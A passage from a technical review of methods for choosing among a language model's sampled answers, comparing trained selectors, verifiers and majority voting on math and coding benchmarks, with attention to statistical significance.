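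The published counts leave some doubt about which mixture the main model used. About 40,000 problems with 16 sets each make 640,000 sets, of which about 173,000 would be hard. Adding 50 easy sets per 100 hard ones would give about 260,000 examples, well short of the reported 446,220. Keeping half of all the easy sets would come closer, at about 406,000. The choice of mixture probably does not affect the main result, because accuracy barely changes between 5 and 50.

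Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure of hard-only training to scarce rewards. This fits how GRPO works, since hard sets include some with no correct candidate, and a small aggregator will usually fail all eight attempts on those and learn nothing. A second cause may be that a model trained only on hard sets can earn more reward by learning to distrust the most frequent answer, which would lower its accuracy on ordinary questions. On AIME 2024, the aggregator trained only on hard sets scored below a plain majority vote, which got 67.9%.

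Having many different sets for each problem mattered much less. With 2 sets per problem instead of 16, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell only from 70.7% to 70.3%. A team with less computing power could use far less training data and lose little accuracy.

RL-trained GenSelect instead controls the mix by limiting the share of correct candidates. Some sets that pass this filter are still easy. For example, if four of eight candidates end in the correct answer, 42, and the other four each end in a different wrong answer, the set passes and majority voting picks 42.

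The filter excludes every set without a correct candidate. On AIME 2025, all eight of Qwen3-1.7B's samples were wrong for 40% of the questions. Leaving these sets out of training doesn't directly reduce accuracy, because no index would have been right, so every attempt would have earned the same reward and DAPO would have dropped the group anyway. But the selector isn't trained to recognize when all the candidates are wrong, and its output format has no way to report this. A user therefore can't tell from the chosen index whether to trust the answer or draw more samples. AggLM's training includes sets with no correct candidate, but its reward encourages it to produce an answer and never abstain.

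A less obvious drawback of the cap at half correct is that GenSelect's RL training never includes cases where a large majority is correct and its answer should be kept. AggLM did so badly without easy sets that it would be useful to see GenSelect trained without the cap.

### Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative to reinforcement learning, trains the model to reproduce worked examples of good judging. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano write 7,470 of these examples. For each GSM8K training problem, they gave it five candidates and the correct answer, and asked for step-by-step reasoning that led to the best final answer. To compare the two methods fairly, they also trained selectors by reinforcement learning on GSM8K alone.

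The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics test sets. All the selectors trained with five candidates.

| Selector size | Supervised, 5 candidates | Reinforcement, 5 candidates | Supervised, 10 candidates | Reinforcement, 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 51.2% | 49.8% | 50.4% | 48.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 52.0% | 51.3% | 49.0% | 55.4% |
| 3 billion | 48.1% | 55.2% | 47.9% | 55.0% |

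Qi and colleagues conclude that supervised training can help the smallest model and that reinforcement learning is better for the larger two. The evidence is clear for the largest, 3-billion-parameter model, where reinforcement learning led by about seven points on average and by 75.0% to 68.4% on the MATH test alone. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, supervised training was slightly ahead with five candidates and well behind with ten. Small differences in these averages mean little, because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions but counts for a fifth of the average, so a single question moves the average by 0.7 points.

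The worked examples may be part of the problem. GPT-4.1 Nano had the correct answer when it wrote them, so its reasoning could justify the right choice without showing how to find it. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the selector has to reach the answer from only the problem and the candidates.

When SSA was trained with reinforcement learning alone, its written reasoning quickly shrank, often to little more than a repeat of the formatting instructions. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning kept the reasoning readable but lowered accuracy by one to two points.

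For the smallest selector, the choice of training problems mattered at least as much as the training method. The 0.5-billion-parameter SSA scored 58.6% on MATH when trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K alone, below the 68.2% of majority voting. Adding MATH problems to its training raised its score to 75.4%, while the same addition raised the 3-billion-parameter version's score by only 1.8 points.

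### Scoring one candidate at a time

Before researchers trained selectors to compare candidates, they trained verifiers to score each candidate alone. Cobbe and colleagues established this approach in 2021. They fine-tuned a generator, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a verifier to predict the label. At test time, the verifier chose among 100 new solutions to each problem. On GSM8K, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer per problem.

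Cobbe and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the generator after two passes through the data, because with more passes its solutions became too similar to provide useful contrasts for training the verifier. They also trained the verifier to predict correctness after every token of a solution. It learned more slowly than a verifier trained to make a single prediction at the end, but eventually overtook it. They suspect that predicting at every token forced the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the answer.

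When candidates are scored separately, a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy improved up to about 400 candidates and then fell for this reason. They reduced the risk by taking a majority vote among the few highest-scoring solutions. With 100 samples, voting among the top three to five worked best.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, let every candidate vote with a weight. Their voting verifier adds up the verifier's probabilities for all the paths that share an answer, and the answer with the highest total wins:

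total for an answer = sum of the verifier's scores for the paths ending in that answer

In the running example, suppose the verifier gives 0.3 to each of the four paths ending in 40, 0.7 to each of the three ending in 42, and 0.9 to the fluent path ending in 17. The plain vote returns 40 and the verifier alone returns 17. The scores total 1.2 for 40, 2.1 for 42 and 0.9 for 17, so the voting verifier returns 42.

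On GSM8K, with 100 paths from OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the plain vote scored 80.0%, the verifier alone 65.9%, and the voting verifier, which combines the two, 82.3%. With the weaker davinci model, the verifier alone beat the vote, 27.0% to 21.3%, and the voting verifier reached 30.6%. The verifier was a small text classifier trained on the sampled solutions to only 1,000 questions, so the gains took little training. But they depend on the verifier. On AIME 2025, Zhao and colleagues weighted the votes by the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, a kind of verifier, and got 39.5%, against 45.9% for the plain vote.

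Li and colleagues also trained their verifier on individual steps, which requires a label for each step. They labeled a step in a wrong path as good if its intermediate result also appeared in some correct path. They labeled the first step without such a match, and every step after it, as bad.

### Reading the generator's hidden states

*TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the one-at-a-time approach but has the verifier read the language model's hidden states. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that the model computes at each token and uses to derive the probabilities of the next token. Earlier studies found that hidden states carry some information about whether the model's reasoning is correct, which a verifier given only the text has to work out again.

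TrajSelector splits each reasoning path into steps at blank lines and takes the hidden state at the last token of each step. A 0.6-billion-parameter model processes these hidden states and gives each step a probability of being right, wrong or neutral. The path's score is the average probability that its steps are right. The generator, Qwen3-8B, does not change during training.

The training labels come only from final answers. Every step in a path with a correct answer is labeled "right", and every step in the other paths is labeled "wrong", although a failed path usually contains many sound steps. The neutral class is meant to absorb these labeling errors. For a step in a correct path, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the combined probability of right and neutral. For a step in a wrong path, the penalty uses the combined probability of wrong and neutral instead. If the model gives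 a step 0.5 for right, 0.3 for neutral and 0.2 for wrong, the penalty is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 in a correct path and −ln 0.5 = 0.69 in a wrong one.

As written, this formula gives no penalty to a model that labels every step neutral. Training evidently did not produce such a model, because the three-class version selected paths better than a two-class version. Yu and colleagues discarded most of the correct paths to balance the data, leaving 133,700 training paths, half of them correct.

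The TrajSelector paper evaluates its method on six contest sets with 260 questions in total, using 32 candidates per question. The averages below give each set equal weight.

| Method | Correct out of 260 | Average over the six sets |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 104 | 46.4% |
| Majority vote | 124 | 54.2% |
| Best of seven existing reward models | 127 | 54.5% |
| TrajSelector | 137 | 58.8% |
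| Oracle (pass@32) | 168 | 71.8% |

The counts for the oracle average 70.2%, so the printed 71.8% looks like an error. TrajSelector closed between a quarter and a third of the oracle gap. Its lead over majority voting was 13 questions, six of them from one set of 100. The lead varied with the number of candidates, from 2.8 points with 16 candidates to 7.2 points with 10, so the 4.6-point lead in the table is a rough estimate.

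The seven reward models were trained separately from the generator, and most scored below majority voting. TrajSelector did better with less than a tenth of the parameters of a typical 7-billion-parameter reward model, which suggests that the hidden states were useful. Commercial models used over the internet normally return only text, which is enough for SSA, AggLM or GenSelect but not for TrajSelector, which needs the hidden states.

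## Does a trained selector beat voting and a single sample on the kind of problem it was trained on?

When the candidates come from the same generator as in training, trained selectors score 4 to 20 percentage points higher on mathematics than a single random sample, and usually a few points higher than the majority vote. The lead over a single sample is well beyond chance, but the lead over the vote is less certain because most tests use contests of only 30 problems.

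### Scores side by side

The table covers RL-trained GenSelect, AggLM and the 3-billion-parameter version of SSA. Qwen3-1.7B generated eight candidates per question for GenSelect and AggLM, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated five for SSA. The untrained selectors are models of the same size that were only prompted. The last column divides the trained selector's gain over majority voting by the oracle gap.

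| Selector | Test set | Single sample | Majority vote | Untrained selector | Trained selector | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSelect | AIME 2024 | 45.4% | 63.3% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 25% |
| GenSelect | AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 52.6% | 38.3% | 54.2% | 60.0% | 22% |
| GenSelect | HMMT 2025 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.3% | 53.3% | 40% |
| AggLM | AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 67.9% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 76.5% | 32% |
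| AggLM | AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 45.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% | 27% |
| AggLM | HMMT 2024 | 22.5% | 29.0% | 29.5% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 57% |
| AggLM | HMMT 2025 | 22.8% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 32.1% | 44.3% | 30% |
| SSA | GSM8K | 89.0% | 91.7% | 61.2% | 93.3% | 95.5% | 42% |
| SSA | MATH | 64.0% | 68.2% | 42.8% | 76.8% | 78.0% | 88% |

On AIME 2024, for example, the vote over AggLM's candidates scored 67.9% and the oracle 76.5%. AggLM gained 2.8 points over the vote, about a third of the 8.6-point gap. It closed 34% of the gap on average over its four contests, and GenSelect closed the same share over its three. TrajSelector, which works from hidden states, closed between a quarter and a third in its own test, so all three methods left about two thirds of the gap open despite their quite different designs.

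On AIME, voting alone achieves most of the selector's improvement over a single sample. On AIME 2024, GenSelect scored 19.6 points higher than a single sample, and voting scored 17.9 points higher. Voting helps much less on HMMT, where it gained nothing over a single sample for GenSelect's candidates, and the selector scored 11.3 points higher than both.

SSA's 88% on MATH is out of line with the other results, and part of it did not come from choosing among the candidates. Some of SSA's correct answers matched none of the answers the grading program had extracted from the candidates, which raises SSA's score but not the oracle's. The selector's size mattered little. The 0.5-billion-parameter SSA scored 92.7% on GSM8K and 75.4% on MATH, within 1.4 points of the largest version on both. One caption attributes these scores to a different generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, but Qi and colleagues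 list the same scores elsewhere under the plain Qwen2.5 model, which is probably the correct one.

### What the training adds

Small selectors do poorly without training. The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter GenSelect scored more than 14 points below the vote on both AIME sets and hardly better than a random pick. Qi and colleagues prompted an untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to read SSA's five candidate answers and state a final one. It scored 61.2% on GSM8K, where choosing one of the five at random would have scored about 89%. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.0%, still well below a random pick.

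Before training, AggLM's model was much closer to majority voting, scoring between 4.4 points below it and 1.2 points above. The same model, Qwen3-1.7B, did very badly as an untrained GenSelect selector, so the difference probably comes from the prompt. AggLM prompts the model to write a full solution, which it can already do, while GenSelect prompts it to write a comparison that ends in a number. Toshniwal and colleagues suspect that such a small model has become too specialised in writing solutions to follow unfamiliar instructions. Training improved GenSelect by 10 to 16 points and AggLM by 4 to 7.

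A larger model can select well without being trained to. An untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, given the GenSelect prompt and the same candidates, scored 65.8%, 55.4% and 38.8% on the three contests, slightly better than the trained 1.7-billion-parameter selector on each. Training therefore let a model almost five times smaller come close to the larger model's accuracy, but not exceed it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports that Kimi-K2-Thinking, a larger model and one of the strongest open models of its time, beat majority voting on contest problems by combining its own answers, also without training for that task.

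Reward models, which score each candidate separately, mostly did worse than majority voting. Zhao and colleagues tested two of them, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, on AggLM's candidates. They used each model in two ways, to pick the highest-scoring candidate and to weight the votes. Across four contests, only one of the 16 results beat unweighted majority voting, by 0.6 points on HMMT 2024. On HMMT 2025, all four reward-model methods scored below a single random sample. The larger model did no better overall than the smaller one.

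That comparison favours AggLM, because AggLM was trained on candidates from Qwen3-1.7B and the reward models were not. Reward models did better in the SSA experiments. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that scores every step of a solution, trained on over three million examples, beat majority voting by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MATH. The largest SSA, trained on about 140,000 attempts, beat this reward model by 0.7 points on GSM8K and 7.4 on MATH.

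AggLM's gain evidently comes from reading several solutions and not only from extra practice on 40,000 mathematics problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained the generator to solve the same problems, its single-sample accuracy changed by −1.1, +1.5, +4.7 and +0.9 points on the four contests, leaving it 6 points behind AggLM on HMMT 2024 and 8 to 21 points behind on the other three.

### How much of the lead over the vote could be luck

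GenSelect scored 1.7 points higher than majority voting on AIME 2024 and 1.6 points higher on AIME 2025, a lead of about half of one problem out of 30 on each set. GenSelect's scores are averages over eight runs of the selector. Toshniwal and colleagues report a spread between runs that is larger than these gains, ±4.0 points on AIME 2024 and ±2.4 on AIME 2025.

Averaging eight runs reduces the noise. If the spread is a standard deviation, the averages are uncertain by about 1.4 and 0.8 points, which makes the gains borderline. But the spread captures only part of the randomness. GenSelect's oracle scores are all whole numbers of problems (21, 18 and 16 out of 30), which suggests that all eight runs judged the same eight candidates per question. A different draw of candidates could have changed the result.

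Two studies of Qwen3-1.7B show how much results can depend on which candidates are sampled. On AIME 2025, majority voting over eight samples scored 52.6% for Toshniwal and colleagues and 45.9% for Zhao and colleagues, who averaged over 16 sets of candidates per question. Differences in sampling settings may explain some of this 6.7-point gap, which is four times GenSelect's gain. On HMMT 2025, GenSelect's candidates had a higher oracle accuracy than AggLM's (53.3% against 44.3%) but a slightly lower majority-vote accuracy. This left GenSelect unusually large room to improve on the vote, so its 11.3-point gain may overstate the benefit of selection. AggLM gained 5.4 points.

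AggLM's results are more reliable because each contest score averages 1,920 answers, with four for each of 16 candidate sets on 30 problems. But 30 problems is still a small number, and Zhao and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also trained seven aggregators with between 5 and 50 easy sets per 100 hard ones or with different numbers of sets per problem. All seven beat majority voting on all four contests, so a lucky training run can't explain the lead. The seven were tested on the same 120 problems, though, so these results are only weak evidence of how AggLM would do on other contests.

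McNemar's test is the usual way to compare two methods on the same questions. It uses only rescues, where the selector is right and the vote is wrong, and regressions, where the vote is right and the selector is wrong. If the two methods were equally accurate, rescues and regressions would be equally likely. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

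The two imaginary selectors from the earlier section on rescues and regressions both gained 4 points on 200 questions. The one with 14 rescues and 6 regressions has p = 0.12, so its lead could easily be luck. The cautious one, with 9 rescues and 1 regression, has p = 0.02. When a study reports only accuracies, readers can't see this difference or work out the p-value.

A selector that gets right every problem the vote gets right must also solve at least six that the vote misses to reach the customary threshold of p = 0.05. On a single pass through a 30-problem contest, that is a lead of 20 percentage points. With GenSelect's candidates for AIME 2024, the vote got 19 problems right and a perfect selector would have got 21, so no selector could have shown a significant gain. *TRUER* (2026) compares several rules for picking among 32 stored answers to each of the 40 AMC problems of 2023. The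 largest gain over the vote was 7.5 percentage points, or three problems, and paired tests found none of the gains significant.

SSA has much better statistical support. Qi and colleagues ran McNemar's test on 2,563 questions, and the lead over the vote had a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻²⁵ for the 3-billion-parameter selector and about 10⁻¹⁴ for the smallest SSA. However, the test pools GSM8K and MATH with three harder sets that SSA had not trained on. The published percentages imply that the largest SSA answered 128 more questions correctly than the vote, and that only half of that lead came from GSM8K and MATH.

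The percentages also allow a rough check of those two sets separately. On MATH, SSA got 43 more questions right than the vote out of 500. The vote was wrong on 159, so SSA corrected at most 159 wrong votes and overturned at most 116 correct ones. Even in that worst case the p-value is about 0.01, so the MATH gain is unlikely to be due to chance. On GSM8K, SSA got 21 more right out of 1,319, and the same worst case gives a p-value of about 0.15. The true figure is probably lower, since SSA is unlikely to have corrected every wrong vote while overturning 89 correct ones, but the pooled test doesn't settle whether the GSM8K gain is real.

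### Comparison with greedy decoding

The single-sample scores in the table are for random samples, and greedy decoding can score higher or lower. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (*Refining Over Resampling*, 2026) compared greedy decoding, an eight-sample vote and a reward model's choice from the same eight samples. The reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-32B, is a ready-made verifier with 32 billion parameters, several times as many as any of the generators. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

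| Generator | Greedy decoding | Majority vote | Reward model's pick | Refinement, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 81.0% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.2% | 29.4% | 29.6% | 58.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.8% | 59.2% | 61.4% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 49.8% | 51.0% | 56.2% |

Selecting answers with the reward model beat greedy decoding by 3.4 to 6.0 points, while majority voting beat it by 2.4 to 4.0. The reward model therefore scored 0.2 to 2.2 points higher than voting, a difference of 1 to 11 questions. Averaged over MATH and four harder sets, the reward model beat greedy decoding by 1.9 to 5.9 points.

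Even voting had no clear advantage over greedy decoding on the two AIME sets. Greedy decoding beat it in four of the eight combinations of model and contest, lost in two and tied in two. Scores ranged from zero to four problems out of 30, so these results are mostly noise.

RL-trained GenSelect, AggLM and SSA have not been directly compared with greedy decoding. On MATH, SSA beat majority voting by 8.6 points, so it would very likely beat greedy decoding too, unless greedy decoding works far better with its generator than with the four generators above. The case is less clear on AIME, but AggLM beat a random sample by 14 to 20 points, so it could still lead even if greedy decoding were several points better than a random sample.

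The last column shows Bilal and colleagues' method, which improves the candidates before voting. The generator continues or rewrites each of its eight solutions, then criticises and corrects the result. It repeats this cycle four times, and the vote counts the corrected answers. This beat the reward model on MATH for all four generators without any training.

The method needs far more computation than voting, and Bilal and colleagues did not test how well voting would do with the same amount. Grading may also explain part of the jump from 29.6% to 58.0% for the smallest model. Their program compares answers as text after light cleaning, so it would treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. Rewriting a solution several times could therefore raise the score by putting a correct answer into the expected form, as well as by fixing a wrong one.

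### Where the gains arise

A trained selector improves most on majority voting when the candidates disagree. Zhao and colleagues grouped their results by how many of the eight candidates gave the most common answer. AggLM's lead over the vote was largest when that count was low, and the two did equally well when it was high.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) measures the same effect for a trained verifier on GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The comparison leaves out questions whose samples were all correct or all wrong, since every method scores the same on those.

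On Countdown, the verifier's error rate was 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for majority voting. Nearly all of the improvement came from the 1,387 questions on which correct samples were in the minority. On these, the verifier picked a correct sample 92.9% of the time, while voting did so about 39% of the time, judging from its overall score. On the other 2,096 questions, both were right more than 99% of the time. Countdown suits a verifier unusually well because anyone can check a proposed solution by doing the arithmetic.

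On GSM8K, the verifier answered about five more questions correctly than majority voting, out of 472. On the 141 questions where correct samples were in the minority, the verifier was right 38.3% of the time and got about 28 more questions right than the vote. On the 331 where correct samples were in the majority, the verifier was right 92.7% of the time and the vote 99.7%, so the verifier got about 23 fewer right.

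### A later test with mostly wrong candidates

If selectors gain most where correct answers are scarce, they should do especially well when at most three of eight candidates are right. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with new RL-trained aggregators, modeled on AggLM and built on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They drew candidates from five models of different strengths and chose sets of eight with zero to three correct answers. The table shows average accuracy across their eight mathematics datasets, weighted equally.

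| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over the eight candidates | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Untrained aggregator | 24.0% | 34.9% |
| RL-trained aggregator | 20.4% | 33.8% |
| Solving the problem without candidates | 23.8% | 43.4% |
| TTT-Consolidate | 33.4% | 56.1% |

The smaller trained aggregator did worse than the vote, and both trained aggregators did slightly worse than the same models without training. Much of the gap between the smaller aggregator and the vote comes from a set of 12 problems, of which the vote got three right and the aggregator none. Without that set, their scores are nearly equal. But the smaller aggregator also did worse on the largest set, 400 olympiad-style problems, where it scored 17.3% and the vote scored 21.5%. The larger aggregator beat the vote on six of the eight sets.

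These results do not overturn AggLM's, because the conditions differed. The candidates came from a mixture of models, only two of which had also supplied training candidates. For questions that the five models always or never solved, Wu and colleagues had stronger models rewrite some candidates to make them wrong or right. They trained their aggregators on 8,000 examples, compared with 446,220 for AggLM, and they had less reason to tune a baseline than their own method.

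The mix of training sets may matter most. Wu and colleagues filtered their training data to favor sets in which most candidates were wrong, although Zhao and colleagues had found that training only on hard sets barely helped.

TTT-Consolidate, the method Wu and colleagues propose, briefly trains a small add-on to the model on the eight candidate solutions instead of putting them into a prompt. The modified model then solves the problem again from scratch. This did better than majority voting with both models, and voting still did worse when it got 18 samples and one and a half times the computation.

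The 4-billion-parameter model also scored 43.4% when it solved the problems without any candidates, almost ten points more than the trained aggregator of the same size scored after reading eight mostly wrong solutions. The aggregator was evidently not making full use of its own problem-solving ability, and the wrong solutions may have misled it.

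## Can the same model write the candidates and judge them?

A model that reasons at length can pick among its own answers more accurately than a majority vote, even without being trained to select. One model can also learn both to write answers and to judge them, with little loss in either. Learning to judge helps a model select answers more than it helps the model write correct ones. In mathematics, adding training in judging to training in solving problems has changed average single-sample accuracy by between −1.7 and +2.5 points.

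AggLM and RL-trained GenSelect came close to using one model for both jobs, because each started as a copy of the model that wrote its candidates. Training then changed the copy, so a user has to store and run two networks.

### Choosing without any training

In 2024 the evidence suggested that models were poor judges of their own answers. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models, from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 to GPT-4-turbo, on grade-school mathematics, trivia, truthful question answering and instruction following. Each model answered a question several times, then chose the answer it judged best. The researchers compared the chosen answer's score with the score of a random answer from the same set.

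Having a model choose among its own answers was significantly better than taking one at random in only two comparisons, both on trivia, where LLaMA-2-70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5-turbo gained 2.1. On GSM8K, choosing lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average, and by 5.9 points for the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B. Giving the LLaMA-2 chat models two or three times as many worked examples of good choices did not reliably help.

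A random answer is usually easier to beat than a majority vote, so most of these models would probably have lost to a vote as well. But the strongest of them already showed small gains on nearly every task. Some also had little room to improve. GPT-4-turbo, for example, got 93.6% of the GSM8K questions right before it chose among its answers.

Jiang and colleagues suspected that training by next-token prediction was the cause, because two models that had learned by filling gaps in text chose better on trivia. Later results count against this explanation. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-0528 also learned by next-token prediction, and in *GenSelect* (2025) Toshniwal and colleagues found that both could choose well with only a prompt. Unlike the 2024 models, these two reason at length before answering.

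Each model wrote 64 solutions to each of 256 contest problems. For each problem, it then compared the solutions eight at a time, and compared the eight winners to find the best.

| Model | Problems | Single sample | Majority of 64 | Model's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 (30) | 78.1% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 (30) | 67.2% | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| QwQ-32B | HMMT 2024 and 2025 (196) | 56.1% | 64.3% | 70.4% |
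| QwQ-32B | All 256 | 60.0% | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME 2024 (30) | 85.9% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME 2025 (30) | 80.5% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | HMMT 2024 and 2025 (196) | 67.5% | 82.1% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | All 256 | 71.2% | 84.0% | 87.1% |

QwQ beats the vote by 12 questions and DeepSeek by eight, and nearly all of each lead came from HMMT. By the paired test from the previous section, QwQ's lead is significant only if QwQ replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one on at most nine questions. For DeepSeek, the limit is two. Toshniwal and colleagues do not report those counts.

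The scores in the last column come from voting. Each model repeated the selection 32 times with the candidates in a different order, and the most frequent choice won. Repetition explains only a small part of the lead, because a single selection run by QwQ scored 72.1% in a related test. The repeated runs add a good deal of computation, which a later section compares with drawing more samples. QwQ may also have been helped by another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, since using it to summarise QwQ's solutions gave a modest benefit in early trials.

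At least one of QwQ's 64 solutions was correct for 85.2% of the problems, and QwQ's own choice among them closed 27% of the oracle gap. The trained selectors in the previous section closed about a third of their oracle gap, with much smaller models and fewer candidates.

### Comparing answers works better than grading them one by one

QwQ did much worse when it graded each of its solutions separately than when it compared them. Weighting votes by the separate grades scored 69.1%, barely above the plain vote, while comparing the solutions and repeating the process eight times scored 73.4%.

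*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with other models and looked for the reason. When a small Qwen3 model graded 16 of its own programs for one task, it gave 12 of them a perfect score of 10, and the one it selected was too slow to pass the tests. A grader that sees one program at a time has nothing to compare it with, so it gives any plausible program a high score.

The alternative method shows the model two of its solutions and asks it to mark each from 1 to 10. A candidate's score is its share of wins, with each comparison weighted by the difference in marks divided by nine. A 9 to 2 result has a weight of 0.78, and a 6 to 5 result has a weight of 0.11. Once every candidate has been compared with at least two others, the method uses the remaining comparisons for candidates with similar scores.

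With 16 candidates per problem, gpt-oss-20b solved 66.1% of the CodeContests problems when it graded each candidate separately and 73.3% when it compared them in pairs. Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes for each of 300 real software bugs, and the first fix worked for 26.3% of the bugs. Grading raised this to 28.3%, and comparing pairs raised it to 33.3%.

Comparing candidates can also lead a model to choose the wrong one. In one published example, Gemini preferred a longer, incorrect fix that changed two files to a short, correct one, perhaps because the longer fix looked more thorough.

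### Why confidence is a poor guide on hard questions

A model could also judge its answers without rereading them, by using the probabilities it computed while writing them. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that weighting votes by these probabilities did not help. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows where the approach fails.

The confidence score at each position in a path is the average log probability of the five most probable tokens, with the sign reversed. If one token has probability 0.96 and the other four have 0.01 each, the score is 3.7. If all five have probability 0.2, it is 1.6. The score rises as the model concentrates probability on one token. A path's confidence is the average score over its tokens.

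Across all the LiveCodeBench problems tested, correct programs by gpt-oss-120b had higher average confidence than wrong ones. But on problems the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong programs averaged 9.03 and correct ones 8.79. Some wrong programs also had extremely high confidence, and a rule that picks the most confident program tends to pick one of these.

The reversal is small, and part of it may come from pooling different problems, because a problem that the model never solves contributes only wrong programs. But even a tie would make confidence a poor guide. On these problems, where the choice matters, a correct program had higher average confidence than a wrong one only 47% to 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. On the easiest third of the problems, picking by confidence was right at least 99.9% of the time, but almost any sample would have been correct.

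Kong and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and test set, with 64 candidates per question. In seven of them, picking the path with the highest confidence scored lower than a single random sample, although one of these was almost a tie. The largest drop was on HMMT, where gpt-oss-20b's score fell from 76.5% to 68.0%.

Their remedy rewards paths that start uncertain and end confident:

score = final confidence − 3 × initial confidence

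The initial and final values are averages over the first and last 20% of the path, skipping the first few tokens. Suppose one path starts at 9.0 and ends at 9.5, and another starts at 8.5 and ends at 9.3. Their scores are −17.5 and −16.2, so the method picks the second path, although its confidence is lower at both ends. The rule is based on the interpretation that a model with several possible approaches to a hard problem spreads its probability among them at first, while one that commits immediately may have missed something. The measurements show only the pattern of confidence.

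With this rule, gpt-oss-120b scored 69.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 65.7% for a random sample. On the hard problems, a correct program now outscored a wrong one 61% to 62% of the time, which is better than chance but still a weak signal. On the hardest third, the rule picked a correct program only 17.2% of the time, up from 13.4% with average confidence. The baseline is a single sample because voting does not work on programs.

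### One network trained for both jobs

Zhao and colleagues tried the simplest version, training one Qwen3-1.7B network to both solve problems and aggregate solutions. As an aggregator, it scored 70.0% on AIME 2024, against 70.7% for AggLM, which was trained only to aggregate. The difference is about a fifth of one problem. Voting over the original generator's candidates scored 67.9%. Learning to aggregate barely changed the network's single-sample accuracy.

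In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect on solving. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters only to judge their own answers. At each training step the model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program marked them right or wrong. The model then read one solution at a time and earned a reward only for a correct verdict, not for solving the problem. Half of the solutions in each batch were correct, so the model could not succeed by always giving the same verdict.

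After the same number of training steps, models trained to judge solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. Averaged over six mathematics sets, the judges had single-sample accuracies of 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, in order of size, and the solvers had 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The judges also wrote shorter solutions, and the 7-billion-parameter judge used about a quarter as many tokens as the solver.

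Training the smallest model on solving raised its majority-vote score on MATH-500 only from 52.2% to 54.2%, so another method could match that result with a small improvement.

Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best. It raised average single-sample accuracy over training on solving alone by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points for the three models, although the two larger ones scored lower on AIME 2025. Combining both kinds in every training step was less reliable. It raised the smallest model's average by 0.9 points, left the middle one's unchanged and lowered the largest one's by 1.7.

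Training a model to judge solutions may help it solve problems by making it better at noticing errors and recovering from them. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partly finished solutions and asked each model to continue from there. The model trained to judge reached the right answer more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve.

They also tested whether the verdicts improve a vote, using 32 samples per question from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each table cell gives the accuracy of the plain vote, then of the vote combined with the model's verdicts on its own answers. OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems, and the Minerva set contains university-level science questions.

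| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% → 3.3% | 52.2% → 52.4% | 22.4% → 22.3% | 14.3% → 10.7% |
| Solving only | 0.0% → 0.0% | 54.2% → 53.0% | 23.4% → 23.6% | 15.8% → 13.6% |
| Judging only | 3.3% → 6.7% | 55.2% → 56.4% | 25.8% → 27.2% | 16.2% → 16.2% |

Only the model trained to judge improved by using its own verdicts, and only slightly, solving one more problem on AIME 2025 and six more on MATH-500. Without that training, the verdicts made the vote clearly less accurate on the Minerva set.

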